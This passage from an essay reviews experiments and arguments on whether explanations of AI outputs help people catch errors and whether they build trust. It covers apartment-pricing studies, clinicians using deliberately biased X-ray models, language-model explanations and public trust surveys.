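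In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The researchers suspected that the figures in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some people a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups that saw one.

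The participants were members of the public with no stake in the sale, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. The apartment was also invented, so there was no true price against which to measure the exact error in each estimate. Still, the experiments are good evidence that understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are separate skills.

Transparency helped the researchers themselves. They designed the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula where it would fail. Caruana's team likewise found the dangerous rule about asthma by reading their model. Both teams were looking for faults in the model, while the participants in the experiments were trying to price an apartment.

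### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations of individual outputs might be more useful than a formula, because they concern the case at hand. Many experiments seemed to confirm this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed a flaw in them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) compares earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and in each the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have looked helpful. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

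Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. Participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent, so they could not get it just by copying the AI.

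Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words or phrases. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Explanations also brought no significant improvement over confidence alone on the other two tasks.

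The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot and people had learned to ignore the AI.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. The researchers tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with it then, but not significantly more accurate overall. For the reviews, they also replaced the automatic highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. People liked these explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the phrases found the AI's help useful, compared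 with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to doubt, even though it doesn't show how the network reached them. In these experiments, confidence scores helped about as much as explanations did. They work only if they match how often the AI is right, and the researchers had to correct theirs because the network's own scores were unreliable.

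### Doctors and a biased model

Doctors might use explanations better than online workers do, because they know what the evidence for a disease looks like. In 2023 Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with heat maps as explanations, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

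Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. This was close to an ideal case for explainable AI, because the fault was serious and the heat maps showed it.

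The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

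The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The experiment casts doubt on whether such a review protects patients. Each clinician judged only nine cases and had little chance to learn how the models went wrong, so the experiment doesn't prove that heat maps are useless to doctors. Jabbour suggests that clinicians would have to understand both the explanation and what it was meant to communicate. A map with bright patches on the ribs may not alarm someone who has seldom seen such maps and doesn't know that the lungs should be bright.

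Heat maps did help DeGrave's team find a fault, but the team was investigating the networks, and it could compare many images and alter them to test its suspicions. A doctor with one patient and one map has none of these advantages.

### Explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heat map and may also be more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues found an early sign of this danger in their experiment. For each logic question, they wrote a short argument for every possible answer, and the arguments for wrong answers misled people.

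In an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect chatbot-style answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. This makes sense because a source gives readers something to check outside the model, and careful readers can spot a contradiction. They can do both even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model actually reached its answer.

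Medical trials are starting to record overreliance separately from accuracy. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors talked to patients simulated by a language model while an AI assistant suggested diagnoses. The researchers predicted that the assistant would make doctors more accurate overall, but also more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis when it had suggested one. Both can happen if the assistant is usually right. Counting only correct diagnoses would miss the second effect, which is the one that matters to a patient with an unusual illness.

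### Whether opacity is why people distrust AI

Von Eschenbach claims that many people distrust AI because it is opaque. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked people how confident they were in a model's predictions. In their first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the black box with eight inputs. In the second experiment, there was no significant difference.

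Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the two have about 4 per cent of their variation in common. Atf and Lewis call the relation "moderate" in the abstract, but on the paper's own scale a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

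By the usual measure, 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results was not due to chance, so explanations probably affect trust much more in some settings than in others. The paper is mainly about AI that does not generate text or images, so its result may not hold for chatbots. The result also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin's remark that interpretable models only allow people to decide whether to trust them, so they may also lead people to distrust them. If an explanation reveals that a system is bad, people should trust it less, but a study that found this would lower the average correlation.

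Opacity therefore seems to be only a small cause of distrust. Surveys of the public are consistent with this, although they can't establish causes. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Deep networks are no easier to understand in China, so something else must account for most of that gap.

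The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen as use grew. Many people use AI despite distrusting it, which is consistent with Ryan's view that people can rely on AI without trusting it.

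When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 why they thought AI posed a high risk to society, the most common kind of answer was that it would weaken people's abilities and their relationships with one another. People who give this answer might object just as much to a system they understood perfectly. But survey answers call for some caution, because people are often wrong about what influences them, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings were. Someone who is uneasy about AI because it is mysterious may tell an interviewer that she is worried about her children's schoolwork.

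A small study from Vienna suggests another cause. Residents helped design a digital tool that estimated their carbon emissions from travel, and its makers explained the data, the calculations and their limits. According to Atf and Lewis, the residents appreciated the explanations, but their trust came mainly from believing that researchers had built the tool rather than a company seeking profit. This is consistent with people trusting the institution behind the technology.

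### Scrutiny and trust

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that the demand for explainable AI conflicts with the demand for trusted AI. A person benefits from an explanation, even a perfect one, only if she examines it critically and considers whether the system might be wrong. But trusting the system, in Nguyen's sense, requires her to stop asking that question. An organisation that tells its staff both to trust an AI system and to scrutinise its explanations is therefore asking for incompatible attitudes.

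According to the paper, explanations still have some value after people stop reading them carefully. Investigators can use them to find out why a system failed, and people affected by a decision can use them to contest it. But if a hospital depends on its doctors to catch errors, it can't count on them to do so when they trust the system.

Scrutinizing an AI system and trusting it are incompatible only if a person must do both at once. A doctor could study a system's explanations while she is learning to use it and trust it afterwards, much as a driver listens closely to a new car for the first few weeks and then stops noticing the engine until it makes a strange sound. But the doctor would also need some signal that she should become suspicious again, and a network can be wrong about a patient without giving any.

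The red warning about the three bathrooms was such a sign. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and alert the user. A doctor could then trust the network on ordinary scans and question it on unusual ones. But she would have to trust the second model too, and it would miss any problem its designers had not anticipated, such as bias that causes errors on ordinary patients.

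The paper on attitudinal tensions considers another solution, in which different people hold the two attitudes. Auditors could examine explanations for faults, while doctors used the system without constantly doubting it. The experiments support this division of labour, since explanations have worked best for people whose job was to find faults. But the doctor may be the only person who can notice that a particular patient is unusual.

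#### The doctor's trust and the patient's

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, separate the doctor's trust from the patient's. They start from the account of trust that Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had defended, on which trusting something means relying on it with little or no checking. Explanations contribute to trust, they argue, only if they meet two conditions:

1. The explanations justify the belief that the system is trustworthy.
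2. Because of that belief, people check the system less.

The first condition excludes a doctor who believes the system is good because the software looks professional or a colleague recommended it in passing. The second excludes a doctor who checks less only because she is short of time, even if she believes the system is good.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can meet these conditions when a doctor uses an AI system. Tests establish how reliable the system is without explanations. Explanations may have helped the engineers remove faults, but the improved test results justify the doctor's trust. Reading an explanation is also a way of monitoring the system, so on their account a doctor who studies a heat map for every patient does not fully trust it.

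The patient is in a different position, because he relies on the doctor and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a patient's skin. The AI is more accurate than she is on average, so she hesitates to overrule it. Then a heat map shows her that the AI relied on pixels nowhere near the mark on the skin, so she follows her own judgement. The explanation has made the doctor and the AI more reliable together, even though the AI itself is no more reliable. If explanations regularly have this effect, patients have a reason to trust doctors who use them. Ferrario and Loi admit that this sounds paradoxical, since the public can trust AI only if it can trust doctors not to trust AI completely.

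Their account explains how someone can accept computational reliabilism and still want explanations. But its second half depends on the prediction that doctors will use explanations to reject bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in nearly the same situation as the dermatologist. The heat map pointed to the wrong part of the body, but seeing it did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. The smaller benefit that heat maps brought with the accurate model is some evidence in the account's favour.

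Ferrario and Loi also suggest that patients can treat the presence of explanations as a sign that a doctor and an AI are reliable together, because hospitals rarely have data on how well particular doctors work with AI and are unlikely to publish it. That seems premature, since the best experiment on clinicians found that explanations did little to protect them from the AI's errors. A hospital could get more direct evidence by including some deliberately wrong predictions in its training exercises and counting how many its doctors catch. It could report the results for a whole department to avoid embarrassing individual doctors, and patients would learn more from those results than from being told that the software provides heat maps.
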